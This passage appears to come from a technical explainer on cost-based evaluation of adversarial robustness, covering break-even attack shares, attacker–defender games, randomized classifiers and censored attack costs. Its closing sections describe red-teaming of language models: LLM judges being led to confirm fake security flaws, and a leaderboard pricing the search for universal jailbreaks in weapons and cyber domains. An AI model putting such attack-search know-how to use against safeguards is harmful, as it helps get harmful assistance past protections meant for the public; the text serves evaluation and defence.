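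The three-strength example shows how congestion can change an attacker's choice. Suppose reviewers can check 100 cases a day and normally receive 30. If an attacker floods them with 150 more, they check a random 100 of the 180, and the system accepts the other 80 unchecked. The attacker incurs the penalty only when a reviewer checks the case, so the chance of being caught falls to five-ninths of its previous value at every strength. With a penalty of 20, the weak attack was the best before the flood, with a net gain of 1.85. Now the weak attack yields 2.36 and the middle one yields 2.50, so the attacker switches to the middle one. The rate of undetected success rises from 28.5% to 58.3%, even though the classifier and detector have not changed.

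Flooding is worthwhile for this attacker if the extra 0.65 per attack adds up to more than the flood costs. If the system blocked unchecked cases instead of accepting them, the attacker would gain nothing from the flood, but the system would also block legitimate users whose cases were in the queue. Before counting a flagged attack as failed, an evaluator needs to know whether the system accepts or blocks unchecked cases and how many cases its reviewers can handle.

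A flood of referrals is at least easy to notice. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest comparing the overall referral rate with its normal range and limiting how many referrals a single machine can generate, but they tested neither idea. An attacker might also target the rule that decides which cases are referred. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) presents attacks on systems that choose whether a model or an expert should handle each case, along with a training method with some theoretical guarantees. An evaluator of such a system has to attack the rule that assigns the cases as well as the model that answers them.

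## How often attacks come and whether a defence pays

Most of the inputs to a fraud detector or a spam filter come from people who aren't attacking it. Robust models tend to make more mistakes on those inputs, and detectors of adversarial inputs raise false alarms on them. A defence therefore causes some errors on ordinary inputs and prevents others during attacks. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks come, which may itself depend on the defence.

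### Accuracy on mixed traffic

Suppose attackers perturb a share $\rho$ of all inputs, the attack share, and ordinary users supply the rest. The model's accuracy on the mixture is

$$A(\rho) = (1-\rho)\,\text{acc} + \rho\,\text{rob}$$

where acc is clean accuracy and rob is robust accuracy. Samsinger and colleagues call this the correct classification rate. The table compares an invented plain model, with 95% clean and 5% robust accuracy, and a robust one with 87% and 45%.

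| Attack share | 0% | 1% | 10% | 16.7% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 95% | 94.1% | 86% | 80% | 68% | 50% | 5% |
| Robust model | 87% | 86.6% | 82.8% | 80% | 74.4% | 66% | 45% |

Write $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ for the clean accuracy that the robust model gives up (8 points) and $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ for the robust accuracy it gains (40 points). The robust model is ahead when $\rho\,\Delta_{\text{rob}} > (1-\rho)\,\Delta_{\text{acc}}$, which rearranges to

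$$\rho > \frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}} + \Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

In the example this break-even share is 0.08/0.48, or 16.7%.

Samsinger and colleagues found similar values for published CIFAR-10 models. Adversarial training had lowered one network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the undefended version was better whenever fewer than about 17% of inputs were adversarial. They also compared four versions of a form of adversarial training that takes less computation. The undefended model was best below an attack share of about 10%, one of the four was best between 10% and 30%, and another was best above 30%. The remaining two were never best, which isn't obvious from their clean and robust accuracies.

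The formula assumes that the attacked inputs are a random sample, which is false when the attacker picks its targets. In the ten-input example, an attacker that gains 4.5 per success perturbs half of the inputs. With 90% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, the formula gives 65%. The true accuracy is 40%, because the attacker chose the five inputs that were easy to flip and succeeded on all of them. For such an attacker, $\rho$ should be the share of inputs it could perturb, whether or not it does, and rob should be the accuracy on those inputs after the attacker has chosen which ones to perturb. In the example the attacker could perturb any input, so $\rho$ is 1 and the formula gives 40%.

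### Assuming a share

The easiest way to use the formula is to assume some attack shares and see which defence does best at each. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) does this for a detector that flags adversarial images from inconsistencies between a network's layers. It counts a flagged attack as a success for the system and a flagged clean image as an error. The table shows overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the fast gradient sign method at 8/255. The first row applies the same formula to the paper's results for the classifier without a detector.

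| Clean images flagged | Attack share 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 92.4% | 91.8% | 85.8% | 59.1% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 81.6% | 73.5% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 88.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 85.9% | 90.9% | 96.0% |
| 20% | 76.1% | 76.3% | 78.4% | 87.7% | 97.1% |

Even the detector's most lenient setting does slightly worse than having no detector when 1% of inputs are attacks. It starts to do better when attacks make up about 1.6% of inputs.

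Yun and colleagues recommend flagging 1% of clean images if the attack share is at most 1%, and 10% if the share is unknown. They base the 10% on the product of the system's clean and robust accuracies, which is a lower bound on accuracy at every attack share. The smaller of the two accuracies is a tighter bound, and it is the exact worst case because accuracy changes linearly as the share goes from 0 to 1. Worst-case accuracy is 84.6% when flagging 10% of clean images and 88.5% when flagging 5%, so an evaluator who knows nothing about the share should prefer 5%.

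The break-even share also depends on how strong the attack is. The detector flagged 5% of clean images and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 99.3% against projected gradient descent aimed only at the classifier, so it was worth using when attacks made up more than about 4% of inputs. When the attack was also designed to evade the detector, robust accuracy was only 21% to 23%, which raises the break-even share to roughly 15%.

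### When a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake

So far every error has counted the same. If an error on an attacked input costs the defender $w$ times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}} + w\,\Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

For the plain and robust models above, the break-even share falls from 16.7% to 2% when a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. It rises to 67% if the attack does only a tenth as much harm.

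*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) proposes a cost model of this kind for companies. It assumes that every attack on the plain model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. If all errors cost the same, the robust model costs less when the accuracy it gives up is less than the attack share times the plain model's accuracy. For a plain model with 95% accuracy and an attack share of 1%, the robust model needs an accuracy of at least 94.05%. If errors on attacked inputs cost ten times as much as other errors, 86.3% is enough.

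The assumption about the robust model is generous. It would put the break-even share for the 87% model at 8.4%, half the figure that follows from its actual robust accuracy of 45%. Raff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models, partly because of the cost of robust training, which they say takes 100 to over 1,000 times the ordinary amount of computation. Suppose an ordinary model costs $1,000 to train and a robust one $100,000, the robust one loses 3 points of accuracy, and 5% of inputs are attacks. Under their assumptions, the robust model makes 17,500 fewer errors over a million inputs, so the extra $99,000 is worth paying over that many inputs if an error costs more than about $5.66. If the robust model lost 5 points, it would make more errors than the ordinary one, so it wouldn't be worth the extra money whatever an error cost.

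These conclusions depend on the attack share, which Raff and colleagues set by judgement. They rate it as low for attackers who can only query the model, medium for attackers with some inside knowledge, and close to zero for attackers who know everything about the model, since anyone with that much access probably has easier ways to do harm. They also suggest estimating the share from data instead, by having experts check a random sample of predictions. If a company checks 300 predictions and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that the share is below 1%, provided the experts can reliably recognise an attack.

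Some of the alternatives to robust training that Raff and colleagues suggest make an attack take more money or effort. A company can require a credit card to open an account, or retrain its model regularly so that an attack soon stops working. But Raff and colleagues regard robust training as one of the only workable remedies for products that an attacker can obtain and study. For example, researchers took apart the anti-virus program Cylance and found text that made its model treat malicious files as harmless.

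An audit measures the attack share under the present defence, and attackers may behave differently under another. A company may see no attacks because it has nothing worth stealing or because its defence makes attacks unprofitable, and it can safely drop the defence only in the first case.

### An attacker who can refrain

Samsinger and colleagues model this response as a game. The defender classifies inputs with either a plain model or a robust one. The attacker controls a fraction $r_{\max}$ of the inputs and can perturb them or leave them alone. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The attacker breaks even at the success rate derived earlier for attacks that may fail, $\mu = (c+L)/(G+L)$, where $c$ is the cost of an attempt, $L$ the penalty for a failure and $G$ the gain from a success. It perturbs every input it controls if its success rate is above $\mu$, perturbs none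 if it is below, and is indifferent if the two are equal.

Suppose the attacker gains 10 from a success, loses 10 from a failure and spends 4 on each attempt, so $\mu$ is 14/20, or 0.7. The attacker controls half the inputs. Attacks succeed 95% of the time against the plain model and 55% of the time against the robust one. These rates include the inputs that each model would get wrong without an attack.

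No pair of fixed choices by the defender and the attacker is stable. If the defender always uses the plain model, the attacker perturbs every input it controls, which is half of all inputs. The defender would then do better with the robust model. But attacks on the robust model succeed too rarely to be worthwhile, so the attacker stops, and the defender would prefer the plain model again.

The game does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, but both sides have to choose at random. The defender uses the plain model just often enough to make the attacker indifferent, and the attacker attacks just often enough to make the defender indifferent:

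$$s^* = \frac{\mu - (1-\text{rob}_2)}{\Delta_{\text{rob}}}, \qquad \rho^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}}+\Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

Here $s^*$ is the share of inputs that go to the plain model, $\rho^*$ is the attack share and $\text{rob}_2$ is the robust model's accuracy under attack. In the example, the defender sends 37.5% of inputs to the plain model, so exactly 70% of attacks succeed. The attacker perturbs 16.7% of all inputs, or a third of those it controls, and accuracy is 80%.

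The formula for the attack share doesn't include the attacker's costs. If $\mu$ rises from 0.7 to 0.8, say because of a heavier penalty, the defender uses the plain model 62.5% of the time instead of 37.5%, but the attack share stays at 16.7% and accuracy at 80%. Within this range, the defender's greater use of the plain model exactly offsets the deterrent. Accuracy changes only when $\mu$ passes the success rate against one of the models.

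| Attacker's threshold $\mu$ | Defender uses | Attack share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | Robust model | 50% | 66% |
| 0.55 to 0.95 | Both, at random | 16.7% | 80% |
| Above 0.95 | Plain model | 0% | 95% |

In this game, the robust model isn't worthwhile if the attacker controls less than 16.7% of the inputs, because the attacker can't attack often enough. Samsinger and colleagues therefore advise against defending a classifier when $r_{\max}$ is at or below the break-even share. They think $r_{\max}$ could realistically be as low as 1%.

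Their advice assumes that both models cost the same to run. Some defences classify each input many times, which makes them more expensive to run and raises the break-even share. If a correct answer is worth 1 to the defender, a wrong one is worth −1, and the robust model costs an extra 0.02 per input, the break-even share rises from 16.7% to 18.75%.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Game for NextG Signal Classification* (Sagduyu, 2022) describes a similar balance. A radio transmitter uses a neural network to find idle moments on a shared channel. A jammer trains its own network to predict successful transmissions and block them, cutting the success rate from 90% to 11%. The transmitter can mislead the jammer by deliberately making some wrong decisions, but this wastes capacity when nobody is jamming. On average, the transmitter's performance in equilibrium was 39% better than under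 constant attack with the defence always on, so a test that assumed constant jamming would have been too pessimistic. It was also 57% worse than with neither attack nor defence, so a test that assumed no jamming would have been far too optimistic.

Samsinger and colleagues doubt that real attackers and defenders would reach such an equilibrium or stay in it. If the defender in the example used the plain model 38% of the time instead of 37.5%, the attacker would perturb everything it controls.

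### Committing to a defence

The defender can get accuracy above 80% by choosing a model first and letting the attacker see the choice. If the defender commits to the robust model, attacks would succeed only 55% of the time, so the attacker doesn't attack and accuracy is 87%. The commitment has to be credible, because once the attacks stop, the defender would gain another 8 points of accuracy by secretly switching back to the plain model.

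Choosing between the models at random for each input does better still, provided the attacker doesn't learn which model will answer. If the defender commits to using the plain model on just under 37.5% of inputs, attacks would succeed just under 70% of the time, so the attacker still doesn't attack, and accuracy is almost 90%.

Being able to commit also changes when a defence is worthwhile. Suppose the attacker controls only 10% of inputs, which is below the break-even share. If the defender uses the plain model, the attacker attacks all of those inputs and accuracy is 86%. The robust model deters the attacker and has an accuracy of 87%, while the mixture reaches almost 90%. A defender who can commit to the mixture gains from doing so once the attacker controls more than about 5.6% of inputs.

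But even a small error in $\mu$ can stop the mixture from deterring attacks. If an attempt costs the attacker 3 instead of 4, $\mu$ is 0.65, and the attacker does better by attacking than by declining. The next table gives accuracy when the attacker controls half of the inputs.

| Committed policy | $\mu = 0.7$ | $\mu = 0.65$ | $\mu = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
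| Plain model on just under 37.5% of inputs | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain model on just under 25% of inputs | 89% | 89% | 62% |
| Robust model only | 87% | 87% | 66% |

A defender who uses the mixture to aim for 90% but slightly overestimates the attacker's costs ends up with 60%. Using only the robust model gives a result 3 points lower than the mixture if the estimate is right and 27 points higher if it is wrong, so the mixture is worth trying only if the defender is at least about 90% sure of the estimate.

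Deterrence also fails if the attacker has a private copy of the robust model and doesn't have to risk a failed attack. Accuracy with the robust model is then 66% rather than 87%, as long as the gain from an attack covers its costs. This is the same accuracy as if the attacker had perturbed everything it controls.

The same reasoning applies to Yun and colleagues' table of detector settings, where each column holds the attack share fixed while the defence changes. Attacks succeeded 28.6% of the time when the detector flagged 1% of clean images and 8.5% of the time when it flagged 5%. An attacker with a threshold of 0.2 would attack the first system but not the second. If that attacker controls half of the inputs, the relevant comparison is 81.6% for the first system against 88.5% for the second. With the attack share fixed at 1% for both, the first system looked better, at 91.6% against 88.6%.

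### Randomising the classifier

Random choice can help the defender in another way: a perturbation that fools one model may not fool another. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* studies this in a game where the attacker pays a penalty. The attacker tries to maximise

$$R_{\text{adv}}(h,\phi) - \lambda\,\Omega(\phi)$$

where $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the error rate of classifier $h$ under attack $\phi$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty $\Omega$ is either the share of inputs that the attacker moves or the average distance it moves them. No input may move further than a fixed limit.

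Without a penalty, the attacker loses nothing by pushing every input towards the decision boundary, including inputs that can't reach it. If there is a penalty for each input moved or for the distance moved, the best attack moves only the inputs that the classifier gets right and that can cross the boundary. These inputs can land anywhere on the far side under the per-input penalty, but stop at the boundary under the distance penalty.

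The conditions on $\lambda$ leave this attacker little reason to decline an attack that would succeed. A success is worth 1 and $\lambda$ is less than 1, so the penalty per input is always less than the gain. For the distance penalty, the proofs also assume that no input can move further than 1, so that penalty never exceeds the gain either. Against an ordinary classifier, the attacker therefore flips every input within reach, just as a fixed-budget attacker does, and the penalty only prevents pointless moves. The paper's assumptions exclude cases where the penalty would outweigh a success. In the ten-input example, for instance, an attacker with a limit of 4 and a penalty of 0.3 per unit of distance would not attack the input at distance 4, because the penalty of 1.2 would exceed the gain of 1.

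Even so, the penalty is enough to rule out an equilibrium in which each side makes one fixed choice. The best attack moves all the positive inputs out of a thin strip just on the positive side of the boundary. The negative inputs in the strip stay where they are, because the classifier already gets them wrong. The strip then contains only negative inputs, so the defender should relabel it as negative. That moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training isn't enough, because a model trained against one attack always leaves a different attack as the best response.

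They then prove that a random mixture of two classifiers can improve on any single classifier $h_1$. The defender uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise uses $h_2$, the best response to the attack on $h_1$. In a small example with points on either side of a line, the attacker could flip the classification of 8 points against the original classifier, 7 after adversarial training, and 6.5 on average against an even mixture.

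The attacker's option to decline matters in the proof for the per-input penalty. Adding $h_2$ exposes some inputs that were safe before, but an attack on them works only when $h_2$ answers, which happens with probability $1-\alpha$. The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Under the second condition, such an attack succeeds too rarely to justify the penalty, so the attacker declines. Without the penalty, these inputs would add to the error rate.

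Pinot and colleagues built a mixture by training one network adversarially and a second one on adversarial examples made against the first. On CIFAR-10 they reported 80% clean accuracy and 55% robust accuracy for the mixture, compared with 83% and 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. On those figures, the mixture would have higher overall accuracy than the single network at any attack share above about 19%.

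Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the 55% was an overestimate. The original test had followed the gradient of the average loss over the two networks, which can lead to a perturbation that fools neither network, even when each has one that would fool it. Their attack goes through the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if the mixture's accuracy doesn't rise. Under this attack, the mixture was less robust than a single adversarially trained model across five types of network on CIFAR-10. The mixture also has lower clean accuracy, so the single model is the better choice however often attacks come.

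Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when mixing two classifiers helps against an attacker with free perturbations. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their robust errors, and let $q$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either one but not both with the same perturbation. If $q > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$, the best policy is to use each classifier half of the time, which gives a robust error of

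$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - q)$$

Otherwise the defender should use the better classifier alone. If two models each have a robust error of 55% and $q$ = 20%, mixing them would give an error of 45%. In the 2020 defence, the attacker could fool the second network on practically every input, so the two errors were far apart and mixing was unlikely to help. The theorem also shows that uneven weights, which that defence used, are never the only best choice. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own method trains mixtures that are about as robust as adversarially trained models, so the benefit they report is mainly that the mixtures need less computation per input.

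By this test, mixing the plain and robust models from the earlier example wouldn't improve robust accuracy unless $q$ was above 40%. The mixture helped in that example because it kept some of the plain model's clean accuracy while holding the attacker's success rate just below the threshold. It would be useless against an attacker with no costs.

The attacker may need to randomise too. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three points on a line. Half the inputs are negative and lie at 0, and the other half are positive and split between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels only the left end as positive, and another labels only the right end as positive. Under attack, either one alone gets every input wrong. If the defender picks between them by coin toss, the attacker has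 to move the negative inputs left or right without knowing which classifier will be used, and the error rate falls to 75%. If the attacker always moves them right, the defender can use the left-end classifier and cut the error rate to 50%, so the attacker should toss a coin as well. Meunier and colleagues prove that when both sides can randomise, strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium always exist. Perturbations within the limit carry no penalty in their game, so the attacker randomises over where to move an input and never has a reason not to attack.

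### If attacks cost almost nothing

Samsinger and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to relying on deterrence. They argue that most attacks of this kind go unpunished and that the reward far exceeds the cost of computing a perturbation, so $\mu$ is close to zero in practice. A rational attacker then perturbs everything it controls, even if the chance of success is slight. Because the attack share equals $r_{\max}$ whatever the defender does, the defender gains nothing from commitment, and the simple break-even share applies again.

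If attempts are free and succeed at a rate $a$, deterring an attacker requires a penalty for failure of more than $a/(1-a)$ times the gain from a success. That is 1.22 times the gain for the robust model, which attackers fool 55% of the time, and 19 times for the plain model. Closing a spammer's account will rarely cost the spammer that much. More robust models need a much smaller penalty. An attacker facing the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench in April 2026 would have failed about 74% of the time, so a penalty of 0.36 times the gain would have been enough.

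Attacks on deployed models seem to be rare, but this is weak evidence that $\mu$ is higher than this argument allows. Raff and colleagues found few confirmed attacks outside research and put this down to the difficulty of carrying them out and the availability of easier methods. Malware authors, for example, can get past anti-virus software with off-the-shelf tools that scramble a program's contents. These obstacles mostly affect whether an attacker starts at all. Once someone has a working method, using it on one more input may take very little effort or money, so the attack share could jump from almost nothing to $r_{\max}$ when a tool becomes available.

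The evaluator then needs to estimate $r_{\max}$ and how much worse an error on an attacked input is than an ordinary one. A thief can disguise only their own payments, which might be 1% of a bank's traffic. At that share, the plain model gets 94.1% of all payments right and the robust one 86.6%. The robust model is still the better choice if a missed fraud does the bank more than about 20 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That is easy to believe when the fraud is a $2,000 transfer and the ordinary mistake briefly delays an honest customer's payment. A ratio that high is much less likely for a spam filter, where a missed advertisement does less harm than a lost message.

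## Reporting a result that depends on a threshold

Most papers report accuracy at a single budget, but an evaluator never knows the attacker's break-even cost exactly. A useful report therefore also includes the accuracy at other budgets and the possible error in the estimated break-even cost.

### Rankings that change with the budget

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. The table gives the networks' robust accuracy at three $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

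| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training produced the most robust network at a budget of 1/255 and the least robust of the four protected ones at 8/255. Papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use budgets in this range, so an author could make adversarial training look best or worst by choosing the budget. Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results at only one budget.

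Testing at a few more budgets doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. A ranking that holds at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 could therefore reverse at 3/255 and 6/255.

A model trained for one budget can also look misleadingly robust when tested at that budget. Risse and colleagues saw the curve change slope close to the training budget on two data sets, one of digit images and one of clothing images. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just past that budget. If so, an attacker with a slightly higher break-even cost would find many more inputs worth attacking than the reported score implies.

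The advice to publish a whole curve goes back at least to February 2019, when Carlini, Athalye and colleagues included it in their guide to evaluation. They wanted the curve largely to check the attack, because success should never fall as the budget grows and should eventually reach 100%. When an evaluator models costs, the curve also lets a reader who disagrees about the break-even cost look up the accuracy at a different one.

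Comparing the model in the ten-input example with an invented rival shows how much this can matter. The rival misclassifies two unperturbed inputs instead of one, and each of its other eight inputs costs 5 to flip.

| Gain per success | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Rival | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The rival is twice as accurate as the original at a gain of 4.5 but useless at 5.5. The mean cost of flipping an input doesn't show this difference, because it is nearly the same for both (4.1 for the original and 4.0 for the rival). If the evaluator is sure that the gain is below 5, the rival is the better choice whatever the exact gain. If the gain could be on either side of 5, the evaluator needs a better estimate of it, because further testing won't settle the choice.

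The curves also have to use the right measure of cost. Risse and colleagues compared two models at typical budgets for two norms, and a different model did better under each norm. An evaluator who can price the attacker's changes should use money as the unit on the horizontal axis, because curves drawn against a norm may rank the models differently.

### Uncertain costs and sampling error

A hypothetical detector looks for fraudulent purchases of $100 gift cards. A thief can resell a card for between $50 and $90 and needs a new $20 account for each disguised purchase. That leaves between $30 and $70 to spend on the disguise, with a best guess of $50. An evaluator works out the cheapest successful disguise for each of 1,000 fraudulent purchases. If the thief could spend $50 on each disguise, the detector would still catch 40% of the purchases.

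With 1,000 purchases, the usual 95% margin for sampling error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{1000}} \approx 0.03$$

or 3 percentage points either way. The uncertainty about the thief's spending matters far more. Suppose the catch rate falls by 8 points for every extra $10 the thief can spend. A break-even cost that could be $20 higher or lower then moves the catch rate by

$$\frac{8\ \text{points}}{\$10} \times \$20 = 16\ \text{points}$$

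The detector might therefore catch from 24% to 56% of these purchases. Allowing for sampling error widens the range only slightly, to 21–59%. An evaluator who reported "40%, plus or minus 3" would be accounting for sampling error but assuming that the thief can spend exactly $50.

Collecting ten times as many purchases would cut the sampling error to 1 point but would not reduce the 16 points of uncertainty that come from the resale price. Knowing that price to within $10 either way would halve those 16 points. A few hours of checking what stolen gift cards sell for could therefore improve this result more than months of extra data collection.

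Errors in the price list have a similar effect. If every disguise costs 25% more than the evaluator assumed, a thief with $50 can afford only the disguises that the evaluator priced at $40 or less, and the catch rate is 48%. An evaluator can allow for a uniform error like this by widening the break-even range. If some prices are too high and others too low, the evaluator has to recompute the minimum costs, because the cheapest disguise for a purchase may change.

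It also matters whether the spending limit varies between thieves or is merely unknown. Suppose a third of thieves can spend $30, a third $50 and a third $70, and they are equally active. The detector will then catch 40% of purchases overall, which is a fair summary. If all thieves have the same limit but the evaluator doesn't know which of the three it is, the detector will catch 56%, 40% or 24%. The average is the same, but a bank that planned for 40% could lose much more money than it expected.

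### Sharp drops and gradual ones

Multiplying the slope of the accuracy curve by the uncertainty in the attacker's gain works only if the curve is fairly straight over the whole range. For the rival model above, accuracy is either 80% or 0% when the gain is between 2.5 and 6.5. Reporting "40%, plus or minus 40" would give as the best guess an accuracy the model never has. The evaluator should instead report the gain above which accuracy drops from 80% to 0%, and the probability that the attacker's gain exceeds it.

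Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, propose a test for telling the two shapes apart. They studied software that scans websites for security flaws and decides for itself whether it has found one. The attacker tries to make it confirm a flaw that isn't there, and the budget is the share of the website's response that the attacker controls. The test itself would work for any curve of attack success against budget:

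1. Leave out the cases that the system gets wrong before any attack.
2. Measure the attack's success rate at each budget, and calculate its total rise from the lowest rate to the highest.
3. If the rise is no bigger than chance could explain, call the curve flat.
4. Otherwise, find the budgets at which the success rate has completed 10% and 90% of its rise. If the distance between them is at most a quarter of the range tested, the curve has a sharp drop in robustness, which the authors call a cliff. If the distance is greater, the change is gradual.

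For the third step, Fujiyama and Shamim set a noise floor that depends on the number of cases $n$ and the average success rate $\bar F$:

$$\max\!\Big(0.05,\; 2\sqrt{\bar F(1-\bar F)/n},\; 2/n\Big)$$

With the 147 cases used and an average success rate of 50%, a difference must be at least about 8 points to count as a change. With ten cases, the minimum would be 32 points, so three extra successes (30 points) would not count.

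The test was applied to a fixed rule and eight small language models acting as judges. Some of the results are below. The breakpoint is the budget at which the success rate has risen by half of its total increase.

| Judge | Rise in attack success | Breakpoint | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 100 points | 2% | Sharp |
| llama3.1:8b | 84 points | 50% | Sharp |
| mistral:7b | 68 points | 50% | Gradual |
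| gemma2:9b | 45 points | 10% | Gradual |
| qwen2.5-coder:7b | 3 points | – | Flat |

Two of the judges have the same breakpoint but different shapes, so reporting only the breakpoint would hide the difference. Most of the test cases came from one application, so these rates may not hold for other software.

A coarse grid of budgets can't show whether accuracy falls suddenly or gradually. Suppose an evaluator tests a model at budgets of 0, 5 and 10 and gets accuracies of 90%, 88% and 12%. Joining these points with straight lines gives a transition about 0.4 of the range wide, which would count as gradual. But the whole drop from 88% to 12% might happen between 7 and 7.1. Fujiyama and Shamim's method returns "unresolved" when the whole transition falls inside one wide gap between tested budgets, and the evaluator then has to test more budgets within that gap. An evaluator who has recorded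 the smallest budget needed to attack each input successfully avoids this problem.

The cutoff of a quarter is a convention, and whether a drop counts as sharp depends on the range tested. A drop that takes 2 units is sharp on a scale from 0 to 10 and gradual on a scale from 0 to 5. For a break-even calculation, comparing the width of the drop with the uncertainty in the attacker's gain is more useful. If the drop is much narrower than the uncertainty, the evaluator should report the two possible outcomes separately.

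### When the search finds nothing

Evaluators have limited time and money, so for some inputs they stop before finding a successful attack. The amount they spent is then a lower bound on what that method needs to succeed, although a better method might need less. Statisticians call such values right-censored and have long analyzed them in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) applies the same methods to attacks on classifiers.

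A cost that exceeds the search cap should be reported as "more than" the cap and never averaged as if it were exact. In the ten-input example, an evaluator who stops searching at a cost of 5 will record the last three inputs as "more than 5". Entering them as 5 gives a mean of 3.2, and leaving them out gives 2.4, while the true mean is 4.1. The cap doesn't affect the median, which is 3.5, or the accuracy at any gain up to 5. At a gain of 9, though, the evaluator could say only that accuracy is between 0% and 30%. The search cap should therefore be above the highest plausible gain.

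When the trials are independent random draws, such as attack prompts picked from a large collection, an evaluator can bound the success rate even if every trial fails. If each trial succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a success, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. If each trial costs $10, the average cost of a success is then at least about $1,000, which is only a third of the $3,000 spent on the trials.

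The rule doesn't hold if the trials aren't independent. Three hundred variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason, and may be no more informative than a single trial. The rule also doesn't hold for an attacker who learns from each failure, because they may use 300 attempts to work out how a filter behaves and then succeed on the next one. An evaluator's 300 unconnected failures can't rule that out.

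### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, used this approach to put a price on breaking the safeguards of leading language models. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 as of the week of 13 July. The team looked for "universal jailbreaks", which it defines as methods that get a model to comply with at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

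The attacker in their model tries candidate methods one at a time in random order. Each method gets a quick screening on 8 requests, and the attacker drops it if it works on fewer than half. A method that passes goes on to a full test of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that works on at least 75% of them. The attacker's cost is the average amount spent up to that point:

$$\text{cost} = \bar c \times \big[8 + \bar s\,(103-8)\big] \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \times r$$

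Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt, $\bar s$ is the average chance of passing the screening, $|V|$ is the number of candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests. The factor $r \ge 1$ raises the cost when the successful methods are near-copies of one another.

In an invented example, an attempt costs 5 cents, 2% of candidates pass the screening, 1,000 candidates have a total weight of 10, and $r$ is 1.5. The attacker makes about 10 attempts per candidate and goes through 150 candidates, which costs about $74 in total. An attacker who skipped the screening and gave every candidate the full test would pay about $770.

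The results were as follows.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Twelve of the 20 figures are capped because no universal jailbreak was found in those cases. For these, Timm and colleagues replaced the total weight in the formula with 3, from the rule of three. The capped figures can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break, or whether either is much harder to break than the $14,200 figure suggests.

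Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. Their calculation supports only the weaker claim that attackers would have to spend at least that much on average. If the average were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would find a jailbreak within the first $1,500.

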